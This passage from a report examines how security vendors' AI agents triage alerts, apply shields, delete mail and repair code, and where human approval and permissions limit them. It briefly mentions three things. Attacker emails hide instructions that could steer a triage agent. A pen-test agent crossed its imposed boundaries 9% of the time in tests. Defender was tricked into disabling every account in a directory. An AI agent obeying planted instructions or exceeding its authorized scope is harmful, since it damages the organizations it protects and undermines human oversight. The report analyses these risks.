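| Attacks with a planted "not malicious" verdict | 46% missed them | 17% missed them |

The last row matters most for agents that close alerts. When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack as the control group, which had only the email. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, analysts who saw its verdict were not significantly more likely to make the same mistake. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group.

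#### Would it help to read the closed emails?

In live use, the product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts read only the rest. Bono defends this, arguing that analysts tend to agree with the agent's "not malicious" classifications, so reviewing these emails would take time and bring little benefit.

His own figures also support the opposite conclusion. The analysts caught 54% of the planted errors and missed 46%. Suppose 100 malicious emails come in and the agent flags 80. If analysts read only those 80 and recognize 88% of them, they find about 70 attacks. If they also read the emails the agent cleared, they would catch 54% of the remaining 20, or about 11 more, for a total of 81. The control group, which had no agent, found 79%.

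Bono reports that the difference between 70 and 79 percent was not statistically significant and that it shrank to four percentage points after he accounted for the analysts' experience. He takes this as a sign that the agent's speed does not reduce protection. That may be right, but a trial with about 50 people per group could easily miss a difference of this size.

Having analysts read the emails that the agent closes would take a lot of time. Among 1,000 reported emails with the same share of attacks as Microsoft's sample, about 118 would be malicious. At 80% recall and precision, the agent would correctly flag 94 of them and close the other 24, along with 858 harmless emails. Its overall accuracy would be about 95%, even though it had closed a fifth of the attacks. Analysts in the trial seem to have needed about two minutes per email. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they only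 make sense as minutes.) Reading all 882 closed emails would take them more than 26 hours and turn up about 13 of the 24 attacks, or roughly two hours per attack found. That time would be easier to justify for an email that would have led to ransomware than for one the recipient had already deleted.

Rereading a random sample of closed emails takes less work. By the same figures, a sample of 100 would contain about three attacks, enough to give a first idea of how often the agent is wrong in the team's environment. Reviewers should not see the agent's verdict, because analysts in the trial missed far fewer of the planted errors without it.

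Comparing the agent with a careful human reader also makes human triage look better than it is. The control group missed about a fifth of the attacks, roughly the same share as the agent misses by Microsoft's internal measurements, and more than half of the emails the group called malicious were harmless. Many teams also ignore alerts, 67% of them on average in the global study that Mohsin and colleagues cite. A team that ignored that share, chose what to read at random and found 79% of the attacks in what it read would catch only about a quarter of all attacks. An agent that reads every email and misses one attack in five is probably a large improvement for such a team, but it may not be for a small company whose one analyst reads every report.

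The trial has other limits. The analysts worked from folders of screenshots and text files and could not search a company's records as they would at work. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than the agent's real ones, since an attack email that the agent misses is probably convincing. If so, rereading closed emails would find fewer attacks than this estimate suggests.

#### From the paper to the advertisement

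Microsoft's marketing has made the results sound better than they were. In November 2025 Pinkston wrote that the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". Bono found that analysts identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails *per minute of their time*. He estimated that 83% of the gain came from the agent removing harmless emails. The 6.5 figure also assumes the perfect score on the 93 emails. If recall and precision are 80% and a fifth of the emails are attacks, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

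Pinkston also reported a 77% improvement in "verdict accuracy", meaning the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). Nearly all of the improvement came from precision, which rose from 42% to 100% because the agent flagged no harmless emails in this sample. Recall, which falls when attacks are missed, rose by only 17%. With the agent at 80%, F1 rose by 48% and recall did not improve.

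By March 2026, Microsoft had published a post attributing these results to "independent randomized controlled studies". A Microsoft employee ran this trial on a Microsoft product, so it was not independent in the usual sense. In the same post, Microsoft claims that analysts worked up to 78% faster. Bono does not report that figure, which may come from another study.

Microsoft still tells customers more than CrowdStrike does, because its paper includes an approximate recall for phishing and measures what happens when the agent is wrong. But that recall covers only reported emails and predates the general release, and Bono expected later versions to do better. Microsoft's published figures include no rate of missed attacks for the identity and cloud alerts, or for the 80% of the queue that Perception's agent can now handle.

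Customers who want to know how often an agent closes alerts about real attacks will probably have to measure it themselves. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* suggested in August 2026 that companies testing the system track its accuracy, its false-positive rate, the time analysts spend on review, and the share of recommendations they have to correct. An agent could do well on all four measures and still close alerts about real attacks, so someone at the company would also have to reread closed alerts and count the attacks among them.

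## Automated remediation: patches, policies, mail and code

Installing a patch, enforcing an access policy or rewriting code changes the systems people work with, unlike closing an alert, and the change usually lasts. Most products prepare such changes but leave a person to apply them. Microsoft's vulnerability shielding, a preview from November 2026, needs approval to act before an attack but not during one.

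### One shield, two defaults

Companies often need days or weeks to install a patch, because they have to test it and find a time when the system can be down. Microsoft reports that 38% of critical exposures from its monthly patch releases stay unpatched for more than five days. Vulnerability shielding protects the vulnerable system during this time with a temporary restriction, called a shield. A shield can limit which computers reach the system, close access paths or tighten permissions. The flaw remains until somebody installs the patch.

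Suppose the payroll server has a flaw that lets an attacker run code on it remotely. In the preview, Microsoft's Risk Reduction Agent can propose shields for flaws of this kind on servers, which by Microsoft's count make up 37% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. If no attack is under way, the process has five steps:

1. The agent ranks the flaw by how exploitable it is, how important the server is, and which attack routes lead through it.
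2. If the company can install a patch, the agent coordinates this through Intune, Microsoft's device management product, and the IT team controls the deployment. If patching would disrupt the business, for instance on payday, the agent recommends a shield instead.
3. The agent simulates the shield against 90 days of real activity and shows the expected impact.
4. A person approves or rejects the plan. Microsoft writes that "nothing is implemented without your approval".
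5. Defender applies the shield and removes it once the patch is fully deployed.

The simulation is a useful check, but 90 days is too short to include work that happens once a year. If an outside accountant's system connects to the payroll server only in January, a simulation in November would show no conflict. A shield still in place in January could then block the connection.

Attack disruption, which is on by default, needs no approval to act during an attack. It blocks the route the attacker is using and shields other vulnerable systems the attacker could turn to. It considers who normally connects to each system and tries to preserve that traffic "where possible". Microsoft describes the 90-day simulation only for plans made before an attack, so the customer may first learn of a side effect when something stops working.

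Microsoft says this automatic shielding uses the same confidence level as the rest of attack disruption, which is above 99%. That figure covers only whether the attack is real, so Defender could correctly detect an attack and still apply a shield that cuts off legitimate work.

#### Exclusions, rollback and shields that outlast the attack

Administrators can exclude devices and apps through Intune, or turn shielding off. Defender lists every active shield with the vulnerability it covers, the affected devices and the reason for it, and an administrator can roll back any shield with one click. It is unclear whether devices already excluded from attack disruption are also exempt from shielding, so a company with a fragile server should check both exclusion lists.

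Shields are temporary, but they may last a long time. Citing Verizon's 2026 data breach report, Wiz, Google's cloud security company, gives a median of 47 days to patch a vulnerability. Customers can also extend shielding to in-house apps and old software versions. A shield normally ends when the program is patched, so if nobody will ever write a patch, the shield could stay in place indefinitely. Microsoft calls shields "time bound" but gives no maximum duration, so a customer should set its own date for reviewing them.

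Customers can use their own detection rules to trigger a shielding plan or an attack disruption action automatically. Such a rule amounts to standing approval. Its accuracy depends on whoever wrote it, and Microsoft's 99% figure would not apply.

### Microsoft Perception: mostly recommendations

The Risk Reduction Agent is part of Microsoft Perception, which has three types of agent. Red agents look for ways to attack the customer, blue agents investigate threats, and green agents reduce the weaknesses that the others find. The table shows the agents other than the triage agent, with release stages from Spcnet.it's November 2026 overview.

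| Agent | What it does | Release stage | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recon (red) | Maps what an attacker could reach | General release | Acting on the findings |
| Web App Pen Test (red) | Attacks the customer's web applications to find flaws | Preview | Authorizing the applications to test |
| Attack Investigation (blue) | Reconstructs an attack and recommends responses | General release | Deciding on the recommended containment |
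| Threat Intelligence (blue) | Turns published reports into structured findings | General release | Using the findings |
| Detection Authoring (blue) | Drafts detection rules and tests them on past data | General release | Activating the rules |
| Posture Prioritization (green) | Ranks weaknesses | General release | Fixing them |
| Risk Reduction (green) | Plans shields, patches and firewall changes | Preview | Approving shields and controlling patch deployment |

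An agent can start work without being allowed to change anything. Microsoft announced in November that customers can set triggers that start the Attack Investigation Agent before an analyst opens the alert. The agent recommends a prioritized response, such as containing an account or isolating a device. If the clerk's account set off such a trigger at 3 a.m., the morning shift would find a finished investigation. Attack disruption, a separate feature, might already have disabled the account independently of the agent.

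The Web App Pen Test Agent is different because its attacks are actions on the customer's systems. Once the customer has authorized an application, the agent tests its login, programming interfaces and business logic for weaknesses. In Microsoft's tests with imposed limits, the agent stayed within the intended boundaries 91% of the time, according to Spcnet.it, and presumably crossed them the other 9%. These were laboratory tests, and the severity of the violations is unclear, but the figure is a good reason to start with a copy of an application rather than the live one.

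#### Which actions count as critical?

On its product page, Microsoft promises approval before "critical" actions in one place and before "high-impact" actions in another, and defines neither term. The page's overview describes the green agents as remediating and hardening systems, but its answers to common questions say only that they prioritize risks and recommend actions.

According to the United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026), which summarizes the technical documentation as it stood in August, high-impact actions "can require" approval before they run. This could mean that customers choose which actions need approval, or that Microsoft requires it for only some of them. The article says buyers should ask whether they can customize the approval rules. TechRepublic likewise wrote that customers would need to establish which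 actions require approval.

According to the documentation, Perception records each piece of work as a session, with the agents' activity, recommendations and approvals. A reviewer can read an agent's reasoning, accept or reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative, or stop the session.

Shields outside an attack also always need approval, and the IT team controls patch deployment. Spcnet.it describes changes to the web firewall on Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for handling incoming website traffic, as proposals. It is unclear what else the green agents may do, now or after an update. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* described the aim as closing gaps "as close to autonomously as possible", so the list of actions will probably grow.

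A customer can test this before relying on it by asking Perception to make a harmless change to a test system and checking whether the session pauses. The customer would have to run a separate test for each kind of action.

### Wiz: the customer decides where to put the approval

Wiz has agents in the same three colors, which ITPro (2026) covered from the Google Cloud Next conference. The Red Agent attacks the customer's web applications and APIs, and the Blue Agent investigates suspicious activity. The Green Agent works out how to fix the weaknesses Wiz has found.

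According to Wiz's *Introducing the Green Agent*, which announced the public preview, the agent starts investigating high-priority weaknesses by itself. It traces the cause through cloud settings, permissions and code, then gives a verdict of "Remediate" or "Ignore" with a confidence score. It also writes the commands or code changes for the fix. If a step could take a service offline, the agent marks it as suggested or optional and includes instructions for restoring the service. With one click, a person can then assign the problem to its likely owner or send the fix to a coding agent.

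The agent also considers past decisions when making recommendations, such as a team repeatedly ignoring similar weaknesses for the same reason. This saves time when the reason was sound, but it can also preserve a bad habit, as can the lessons that analysts teach Microsoft's triage agent.

Carrying out a fix in the cloud requires another feature, Remediation and Response, which Wiz put into public preview after July 2026. The customer first chooses response actions from a catalog, or writes its own, and deploys them in its cloud environment. The Green Agent can then offer the relevant actions to run with one click. If the customer has not deployed an action that revokes permissions, for example, the agent can recommend revoking them but can't offer a one-click fix. Wiz says the actions can be undone.

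To remove the click, the customer builds a workflow. Wiz gives an example for each of three levels of autonomy:

| Wiz's label | What starts the workflow | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Human-led | A weakness in production that could give an attacker more privileges | The security team gets a message and decides what to do |
| Human-in-the-loop | A critical weakness on a cloud server with access to sensitive data | A developer reviews the fix, and the workflow revokes excess permissions only after approval |
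| AI-led | A low-severity weakness in internal tools | The workflow assigns the problem to the code's author and proposes a code change if the agent recommends a fix |

Even the AI-led example ends with a proposed change. But in one example Wiz gave when it introduced workflows, a high-confidence verdict automatically triggers a fix, such as blocking public access to stored files or patching a vulnerable server, and the cloud security team gets a summary afterwards. Lower-confidence fixes go to a developer for approval.

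A customer can therefore let Wiz make lasting changes without approving each one, but has to set this up. The weak point is the confidence score, because Wiz does not say in either post how often high-confidence recommendations are wrong. A cautious team could first run the workflow with an approval step and count how many high-confidence fixes its developers reject. It is unclear whether any of Wiz's ready-made workflow templates are active by default.

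Wiz and Microsoft both leave preventive fixes to the customer unless an administrator has automated them. During an attack, however, Microsoft applies shields automatically by default, while the workflows Wiz describes run only after the customer has configured them.

### Access policies that start by doing nothing

Administrators use Conditional Access, part of Microsoft Entra, to set rules for who may sign in, from where and with what proof of identity. A rule requiring a managed company laptop might have stopped the intruder who had the payroll clerk's password, but it would also lock out an employee who works from a personal computer. A mistake in a rule that applies to all users can lock out much of the company, whereas isolating one laptop affects only that device.

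Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent can write Conditional Access policies and create them in report-only mode, in which Entra records what a policy would have done to each sign-in but doesn't enforce it. It is unclear whether a newly set-up agent creates these policies without asking first.

Microsoft's undated *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes how an administrator can enforce a policy in phases. This capability is on by default, which only means that the agent may suggest a rollout plan for any report-only policy that covers all users. Someone with at least the Security Administrator role has to review the plan and start it.

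The plan has five phases, so the company needs at least five groups of users. The agent generally starts with small groups and those that earlier policies have affected little, and leaves larger or riskier groups for later. The administrator can move groups between phases that have not started. When the first phase begins, Entra enforces a copy of the policy for the first group, while the original stays in report-only mode for everyone. The administrator then decides when to advance, go back or apply the policy to all groups.

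Microsoft writes in its step-by-step instructions that the "Start phased rollout" button creates the new policy in report-only mode, but elsewhere on the same page it writes that the new policy is turned on when the first phase starts. Enforcement may therefore begin with the click, so starting a rollout just before a weekend is risky.

#### The automatic step is backwards

The agent pauses a rollout without approval if the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during a phase, and the administrator gets a report on the failures. According to the page's FAQ, the enforced policy also goes back to report-only mode.

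The threshold is a percentage of sign-ins, so its effect depends on the size of the group. In a phase with 40 sign-ins, five failures stop the rollout, and all five could come from one person trying repeatedly. The policy could block 1,000 sign-ins in a phase with 10,000 without stopping the rollout. Administrators should therefore watch the failures in later phases even if the rollout continues.

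Automatically returning the policy to report-only mode is an unusual security action because it removes a protection. Microsoft's choice makes sense here because the customer was already working without the policy before the rollout. Leaving a faulty policy in place until an administrator woke up could keep staff out of their accounts all night.

### Patches and device policies in Intune

Intune has its own agents for making lasting changes to laptops and other devices. The Vulnerability Remediation Agent continuously uses Defender data to find weaknesses, rank them by risk and recommend fixes. Microsoft writes that IT administrators review and approve the fixes, so the agent speeds up the decision but does not apply patches without approval.

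Another agent, the Policy Configuration Agent, converts written requirements, such as a security standard, into Intune policies with the corresponding device settings. Microsoft says the agent creates these policies automatically, but assigning them to devices is a separate step in Intune. It is not established whether the agent can assign them without an administrator.

When an administrator asks to run a script on company devices, the Change Review Agent examines the request using information from Intune, Entra and Defender. Before the script is deployed, the agent recommends approving or rejecting the request, but a person makes the decision.

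Seeing the agent's recommendation may weaken the approval step as well as help it. In Bono's phishing trial, a wrong "not malicious" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss an attack. Reviewing a script is a different task, so the effect could be smaller or larger. Teams could ask reviewers to write down their own judgment before they open the agent's recommendation.

### Mail, before and after delivery

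A Microsoft Defender preview isolates emails before delivery if they contain malicious instructions for AI systems. Such an email might tell the AI assistant that summarizes a clerk's inbox to forward her payslips to an outside address. The software has to hold the email immediately because an assistant could process it as soon as it arrives. It is not established whether the preview is on by default.

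Defender for Office 365 can remove delivered email in two main ways. Zero-hour auto purge acts on messages that Microsoft's filters recognize as malicious only after delivery. If a customer's mail policies enable it, it needs no approval for each message. An automated investigation can also propose deleting suspicious messages and wait for someone to approve the deletion.

Actions can wait for approval longer than the customer intended if staff lack the right permissions. In *Can't find correct RBAC permissions to approve AIR actions*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, a user named RSKadish described setting up a custom role that supposedly included the right to approve pending actions, but got an error when trying to approve proposals to "soft delete" emails. Only the broader Security Administrator role worked, and another user replied that this role was necessary. The thread is undated, so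 Microsoft may have changed this since.

If the intruder in the clerk's account has sent a fake invoice to 30 colleagues, an investigation might find all 30 copies within minutes, but they would stay in the inboxes until somebody with the right role approved the deletion. A night-shift analyst without that role might see the proposed deletion but be unable to approve it.

An administrator can recover a soft-deleted message for a limited time, so the approval step protects against a fairly mild mistake, such as removing a real invoice for a few hours. A company that gets many phishing emails may reasonably want these deletions to run automatically. It is not established which removals a new customer had on by default in late 2026, or which ones it could switch from proposals to automatic deletion.

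### Code repairs arrive as proposals

Tools that repair code usually deliver the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the main version of a program until someone merges it. Developers can read the change, run tests and reject it. Products from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz work this way.

Microsoft's tool, codenamed MDASH, is in preview. It splits a codebase of up to 5 GB into logical units and examines them in stages, according to Spcnet.it. Developers can run it from the Defender portal, from the command line or in their automated build and test pipeline. They can review the proposed fixes on their computers or receive them as pull requests.

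Palo Alto Networks' AppSec Agent has an earlier decision point. It analyzes vulnerabilities in code and mistakes in the files that define a company's cloud systems, then presents a complete plan. Teams can approve, edit or refine the plan before it runs, according to the company's *Level Up Your AppSec Team with an Agentic Workforce*. The agent can then open a pull request, so a person can stop the fix either before the plan runs or when reviewing the pull request.

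Wiz's Green Agent uses skills from CodeMender, Google's code repair agent, to trace a weakness to the source code and write a fix. A person can turn the fix into a pull request with one click, or a workflow can do so automatically. If the workflow does it, the first person to make a decision is the developer who reviews the pull request.

A pull request guarantees human review only if the customer's code platform requires it. Some companies set their platform to merge changes automatically once the tests pass. If that setting covers a repair agent's pull requests, the agent's fixes could reach the live product without anyone reading them, even though the security vendor could truthfully say that its agent only proposes changes.

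A workflow that turns a backlog of 600 minor weaknesses into 600 pull requests moves the work from the security team to the developers. A developer with 40 proposed fixes to read in one morning may well start approving them without checking them properly. Releasing the proposals in small batches would make careful review more likely.

### Do lasting changes wait more often?

One might expect vendors to automate temporary measures and ask before making lasting changes, because mistakes in temporary measures are easier to undo. The table compares the main examples, including some from Defender and XSIAM.

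| Action | Temporary or lasting | Does it wait for a person as delivered? |
|---|---|---|
| Containing devices and accounts in Defender | Temporary | No |
| Shielding a system during an attack | Temporary | No |
| Shielding a system before an attack | Temporary | Yes |
| Isolating a computer with XSIAM's agent | Temporary | Yes |
| Soft-deleting mail after an investigation | Temporary at first, since an administrator can recover it | Yes, in the case RSKadish describes |
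| Removing malicious files in Defender | Potentially lasting | No at the Full automation level |
| Installing a patch that Intune's agent recommends | Lasting | Yes |
| Enforcing an agent's Conditional Access policy | Lasting | Yes |
| Repairing code with MDASH, AppSec Agent or Green Agent | Lasting | Yes, unless the customer's platform merges changes automatically |

Three of the four lasting changes wait for a person's approval, compared with three of the five temporary ones. This difference is in the expected direction but small. These rows are not a random sample, and adding or removing a product could change the result.

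File removal is the main exception among lasting changes. Vendors and customers have had years to get used to automatic malware removal, and removing one file from one computer usually affects fewer people than enforcing a new login policy. How much damage a change is likely to do may matter as much as how long it lasts.

Urgency explains some of the exceptions among temporary measures. The two kinds of shielding are the best comparison because both use the same type of control, and Microsoft can reverse either one. Taking a few hours to review the plan would probably do little harm before an attack, but during one it could give the intruder time to reach the server, so Microsoft does not wait.

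Urgency doesn't fully explain the default settings either. XSIAM's agent waits for approval to isolate a computer even when it is responding to a critical issue, and a malicious email stays where someone may open it while its deletion awaits approval. Vendors have made different choices about the same delay. A cautious default also doesn't limit what a customer can automate later. A Wiz customer can build a workflow that patches a server without approval, although most products leave patching to a person.

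## Permissions and approval: what limits an agent in practice

A security product's settings determine which actions it attempts, but it can complete only those permitted to the account it works through. An administrator can turn on email deletion in a console within a minute, but the deletions will fail if the account has no right to delete email.

A cautious default gives a buyer less protection when the product works through a powerful account, because one changed setting or update may be enough to make it act without approval. With a narrow account, somebody would also have to widen its permissions.

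### An agent with no right to isolate a device

Software needs an identity, an account that other systems recognize, before it can read or change a company's data. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent closes alerts that it classifies as false alarms. Its setup wizard offers administrators two kinds of identity, and Microsoft recommends creating a new one for the agent, with a role that contains only the permissions it needs. The table lists the main permissions the agent needs and two it does not, as Microsoft defined them in April 2026.

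| Permission | What it allows | Does the agent need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security data basics (read) | Viewing incidents, alerts, devices and reports | Yes |
| Alerts (manage) | Managing alerts, starting automated investigations, running scans, collecting evidence packages and changing device tags | Yes |
| Email & collaboration content (read) | Viewing and downloading emails and attachments | For email alerts |
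| Response (manage) | Taking response actions, and approving or dismissing pending ones | No |
| Email & collaboration advanced actions (manage) | Moving and deleting emails | No |

With such a role, the agent can close an alert about the payroll clerk's account, but it can't isolate her laptop or delete the fake invoice from her colleagues' inboxes.

The role still grants somewhat more access than the agent's job involves. "Alerts (manage)" covers scans and investigations as well as closing alerts. For email alerts, Microsoft requires permission to read message content in general, although it also has a narrower permission for messages attached to alerts about user-reported email, which are the email alerts the agent handles. The agent may need the wider permission to compare a reported email with others, but Microsoft doesn't explain why it requires it.

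The wizard's other option is to connect the agent to an existing user account, which gives the agent all of that account's permissions. Microsoft advises customers who choose this option to create a dedicated account with minimal permissions. An administrator in a hurry might instead use their own account, which probably has permission to isolate devices and change security settings.

An administrator's account would give the agent extra rights without changing its task, and Microsoft describes no function that would use those rights. But the agent reads emails from attackers, some of whom now hide instructions for AI systems in their messages. If such an email steered the agent, the account's permissions would limit the damage, and an administrator's account has few restrictions. Even an agent with narrow rights can do harm. As theCUBE Research points out, a properly authorized agent can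 still take a risky action. For example, an agent that can only manage alerts could close the alert about a real attack.

When a company connects an existing account to the agent, that account can't use Microsoft's system for granting administrator rights only for a limited time, because the agent works continuously in the background. Any powerful rights the account has are therefore permanent. Staff also need at least the same permissions as the agent to see its results, so a company that gives its agent an administrator's account must either give equally broad rights to the analysts who check it or leave them unable to see its work.

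### An account that can disable anyone

Defender for Identity, the Microsoft product that protects Active Directory, works through a much more powerful account. Its sensor, a monitoring program, runs on the domain controllers, which hold the company's accounts. When Defender disables an Active Directory account during an attack, the sensor carries out the command, by default as LocalSystem, according to Microsoft's instructions from June 2026.

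LocalSystem is a built-in account that Windows uses for its own services. Nobody signs in with it. On an ordinary laptop, it controls only that laptop. On a domain controller, it also controls the directory, and domain controllers copy directory changes to one another. LocalSystem can therefore disable any account in the domain, including the chief administrator's.

Customers with version 2 of the sensor can replace LocalSystem with a service account that has fewer rights. The administrator creates the account and gives it the right to change the property that marks a user as disabled and, if the company wants, to reset passwords. These rights can cover the whole domain or only one organizational unit (a folder of accounts). If the company leaves out the folder with its executives, Defender can't disable the finance director in Active Directory, even if somebody removes her from the exclusion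 list. This limit doesn't apply to cloud accounts, which Defender can disable in another way.

Version 3 of the sensor always uses LocalSystem. Microsoft has made activation of this newer sensor generally available, so customers will probably lose the option of using an account with fewer permissions as they move to it. They can still exclude accounts from attack disruption, but an exclusion is a setting that can be changed. In June 2026 Microsoft listed eight roles that can configure attack disruption, including Helpdesk Administrator. Only a Global or Security Administrator can change a device group's automation level.

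Microsoft recommends LocalSystem even to customers who have a choice, and there is a reasonable case for it. A separate service account gives attackers another target. Microsoft warns that if a company also uses the account on other servers, an attacker who takes over one of them could retrieve the account's password and start disabling accounts. LocalSystem has no such password, and an attacker who controls a domain controller already controls the domain, so the default gives an attacker little that they don't already have. But LocalSystem does nothing to contain a mistake by Defender. The SANS paper describes tricking Defender into disabling every account in a directory, which its permissions allowed.

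According to Palo Alto Networks, an agent in Cortex AgentiX can take only the actions assigned to it, and only within the existing permissions of the person using it. If a junior analyst isn't allowed to isolate computers, an agent working for that analyst can't isolate them either. If an administrator made the same request, the administrator's permissions would apply.

Speakers at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 recommended giving each agent its own identity, permissions specific to its task, and an audit trail, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). The triage agent meets this standard if the customer follows Microsoft's recommendation. Defender for Identity doesn't, because it shares the LocalSystem account with the rest of the operating system.

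### An approval, from the alert to the log

An agent with enough permission may still have to wait for a person's approval. Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email protection, has one of the best-documented approval steps. That step also outlasted its counterpart for computers, since the change described in Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026) didn't affect the email version.

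If one of the clerk's colleagues reports the fake invoice, the report raises an alert, which starts an automated investigation. The software groups all messages that contain the same malicious file or link into a cluster and proposes soft-deleting them. In other cases, it might propose turning off mail forwarding to an outside address.

Anyone with the right permission can approve or reject an action that Defender proposes. The proposal appears in the incident, in the investigation and in the Action center's list of pending actions. In May 2026, Microsoft described two ways to get that permission. In the newer permission system, the approver needs the right to take advanced actions on email. In the older one, the approver needs a general security role, for which Security Reader is enough, and the Search and Purge role, which only two groups have by default.

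RSKadish's custom role contained "Response (manage)", but Microsoft names a different permission for email. This may explain the error, although the reply in that thread pointed to Security Administrator. A company should check that its approvers' accounts can approve actions before it needs them at night.

According to Microsoft, the approver can open the proposal and select "Approve" to start the deletion or "Reject" to prevent it. Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365* stated in late 2024 that the proposal times out after a week if nobody selects either. The invoice then stays in the inboxes unless another tool removes it.

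The approval step covers deletions, but not the closing of alerts. If an investigation finds no threat, Defender resolves the alert by itself.

#### Who can remove the question

An administrator can switch off the approval step for some deletions. According to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* (October 2025), the administrator can select message clusters built around a malicious file, those built around a malicious link, or both, and Defender then soft-deletes them without approval. Microsoft's May 2026 overview says that "No remediation actions happen automatically", but this is true only of the default settings.

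Clusters of more than 10,000 messages still require approval, but this cap protects against only the largest mistakes. If Defender wrongly judged a link in a company newsletter to be malicious, it could remove 9,000 copies before anyone reviewed them.

Setting up these investigations requires a role such as Security Administrator, so an analyst who may only approve deletions can't remove the approval requirement. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant role based access control* similarly separates the right to use agents from the right to create, change and delete actions, so a customer can let analysts work with an agent without letting them edit its actions. The right to edit actions is probably also needed to remove the mark that makes an agent ask before isolating a computer.

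In CrowdStrike's product, the person who builds a workflow decides whether it requires approval, and CrowdStrike describes the deadline for an answer as optional. People who can edit an agent can also affect workflows they never open. Yovanovich found that when he added a tool to an agent and published the change, existing workflows picked up the new tool. A workflow could therefore be running an agent that has more tools than it had when someone reviewed the workflow.

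#### What the log shows

Defender records finished email actions in the Action center's history. If it deleted a cluster of emails without approval, the "Decided by" field contains the word "Automation". A team can use this field to count these deletions, but not to identify the administrator who allowed automatic deletion. The deletions also appear in Microsoft's email search tools.

If someone approved the same cluster within the previous hour, Defender doesn't repeat the deletion, and the history shows no action details for the duplicate. Staff can undo a deletion by moving the messages back to the inbox, if the mailbox still has them.

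Microsoft says the triage agent's decisions and reasoning also go into the audit log of Purview, the company's compliance product. An auditor can look up why the agent closed an alert, but only if someone suspects the alert should have stayed open.

### Approving without reading

An approval step is useful only if the approver examines the proposed action. Nobody seems to have published how often security teams approve actions without examining them, and the available evidence is indirect.

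The best evidence is Bono's phishing trial, in which the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdicts misled many analysts. The analysts were classifying emails rather than approving actions, and they knew they were being studied. They might well rely on the agent more during an ordinary shift with a longer queue.

ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that analysts and engineers tend to assume the machine reasons better than they do, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In its example from aerospace and defense, a security strategy might depend on a person noticing a 0.05-millimeter deviation in an agent's 10,000-line log. The paper offers no measurements to support its argument, but few people would catch that deviation even if they distrusted the machine.

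The design of the approval screen can also encourage haste. Microsoft's *Prioritize and manage Automated Investigations and Response (AIR)* described the Action center in 2024 as gathering pending actions "for quick approval". For the older investigations on computers, staff could select several actions of the same type and approve them together, according to Microsoft's *Visit the Action center to see remediation actions*. Palo Alto Networks calls the check on sensitive actions "a quick manual review". Quick approval is harmless when 30 proposals concern copies of one invoice, because they need only one decision, but it is riskier when they concern 30 different files that happen to share the label "Quarantine file".

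Some requests get no answer. In July 2026, Microsoft announced that it would delete requests that had been pending since before June in Microsoft 365's list of agents. These were administrative requests rather than responses to attacks, so they are weak evidence about security teams, but they do suggest that people leave approval requests pending for weeks.

#### The argument from speed

Some security leaders want fewer approvals because attacks have become too fast to wait for them. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026), a report from the RSAC conference in March, quotes Francis deSousa, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, calling a human in the loop "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". He also said a breach can now take as little as 30 seconds. In August, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say*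 (2026) reported similar advice from Black Hat.

Google sells security agents, so deSousa has an interest in the conclusion, but it is hard to dispute that a person who has to wake up, sign in and read a proposal will take longer than 30 seconds. Much of the automation would too, since Defender needed about two minutes at QNET. If an attack lasts only half a minute, narrow permissions on the stolen account would help more than removing the approval step, because they limit what the attacker can reach before any response begins.

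The security leaders whom IANS covered at the same Black Hat conference still wanted human oversight of high-risk actions. They and DeSousa may disagree less than it seems. DeSousa was talking about "a lot of" defense processes, not all of them, and ending a suspicious session at night is less disruptive than deleting a server. They would probably disagree about disabling an important account, which is both urgent and disruptive.

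ASIS International proposes that people audit the rules and limits under which agents work instead of approving individual transactions. That requires someone who can stop an agent quickly when a rule turns out to be wrong. In an early preview of a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. The poll covered AI systems in general, and a security product may be easier to stop than most. However, switching off attack disruption completely requires opening a support case.

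### Approval by contract

Many companies have no staff on duty at night to approve security actions. They pay a managed security provider to watch their systems and respond on their behalf, under a contract that authorizes at least some actions in advance. When the provider replaces some of its analysts' decisions with software, the customer may not have to approve the change.

Blackpoint Cyber released an agent of this kind in July 2026. It protects Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts, mostly for small companies whose IT is run by a managed service provider. *Blackpoint launches AI tool to halt identity attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the agent can suspend an account, force a password reset and end active sessions if its confidence is high enough. It sends other cases to a human analyst with its reasoning.

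An example on Blackpoint Cyber's website closely resembles the clerk's case. The agent detects a login from an unapproved country at 12:09:00. It suspends the account 11 seconds later, then ends the sessions and forces a password reset 7 seconds after that. Blackpoint's analysts get the notification at 12:09:21. If the login came from the clerk on holiday, she would be locked out before any analyst knew about it.

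Blackpoint Cyber's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds* describes the agent as acting within limits that the company's own analysts chose. The customer doesn't set the confidence threshold. In *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026), chief executive Gagan Singh says the company had long allowed the agent only to recommend actions, while analysts compared each recommendation with what they would have done. That is a sensible way to introduce automation, and Blackpoint is still validating automatic containment on computers. The published figures are about speed, with an average of less than two minutes, and neither Lagonsin nor Fairfield reports how often the agent suspended the wrong account.

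Blackpoint Cyber includes the agent in every tier of its identity service at no extra cost. It is unclear whether the agent was turned on automatically for existing customers, and whether customers can keep the service but limit the agent to recommendations. The small company whose accounts are at stake may also have no direct say in the decision, since it hires a service provider that in turn hires Blackpoint.

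#### A signature first

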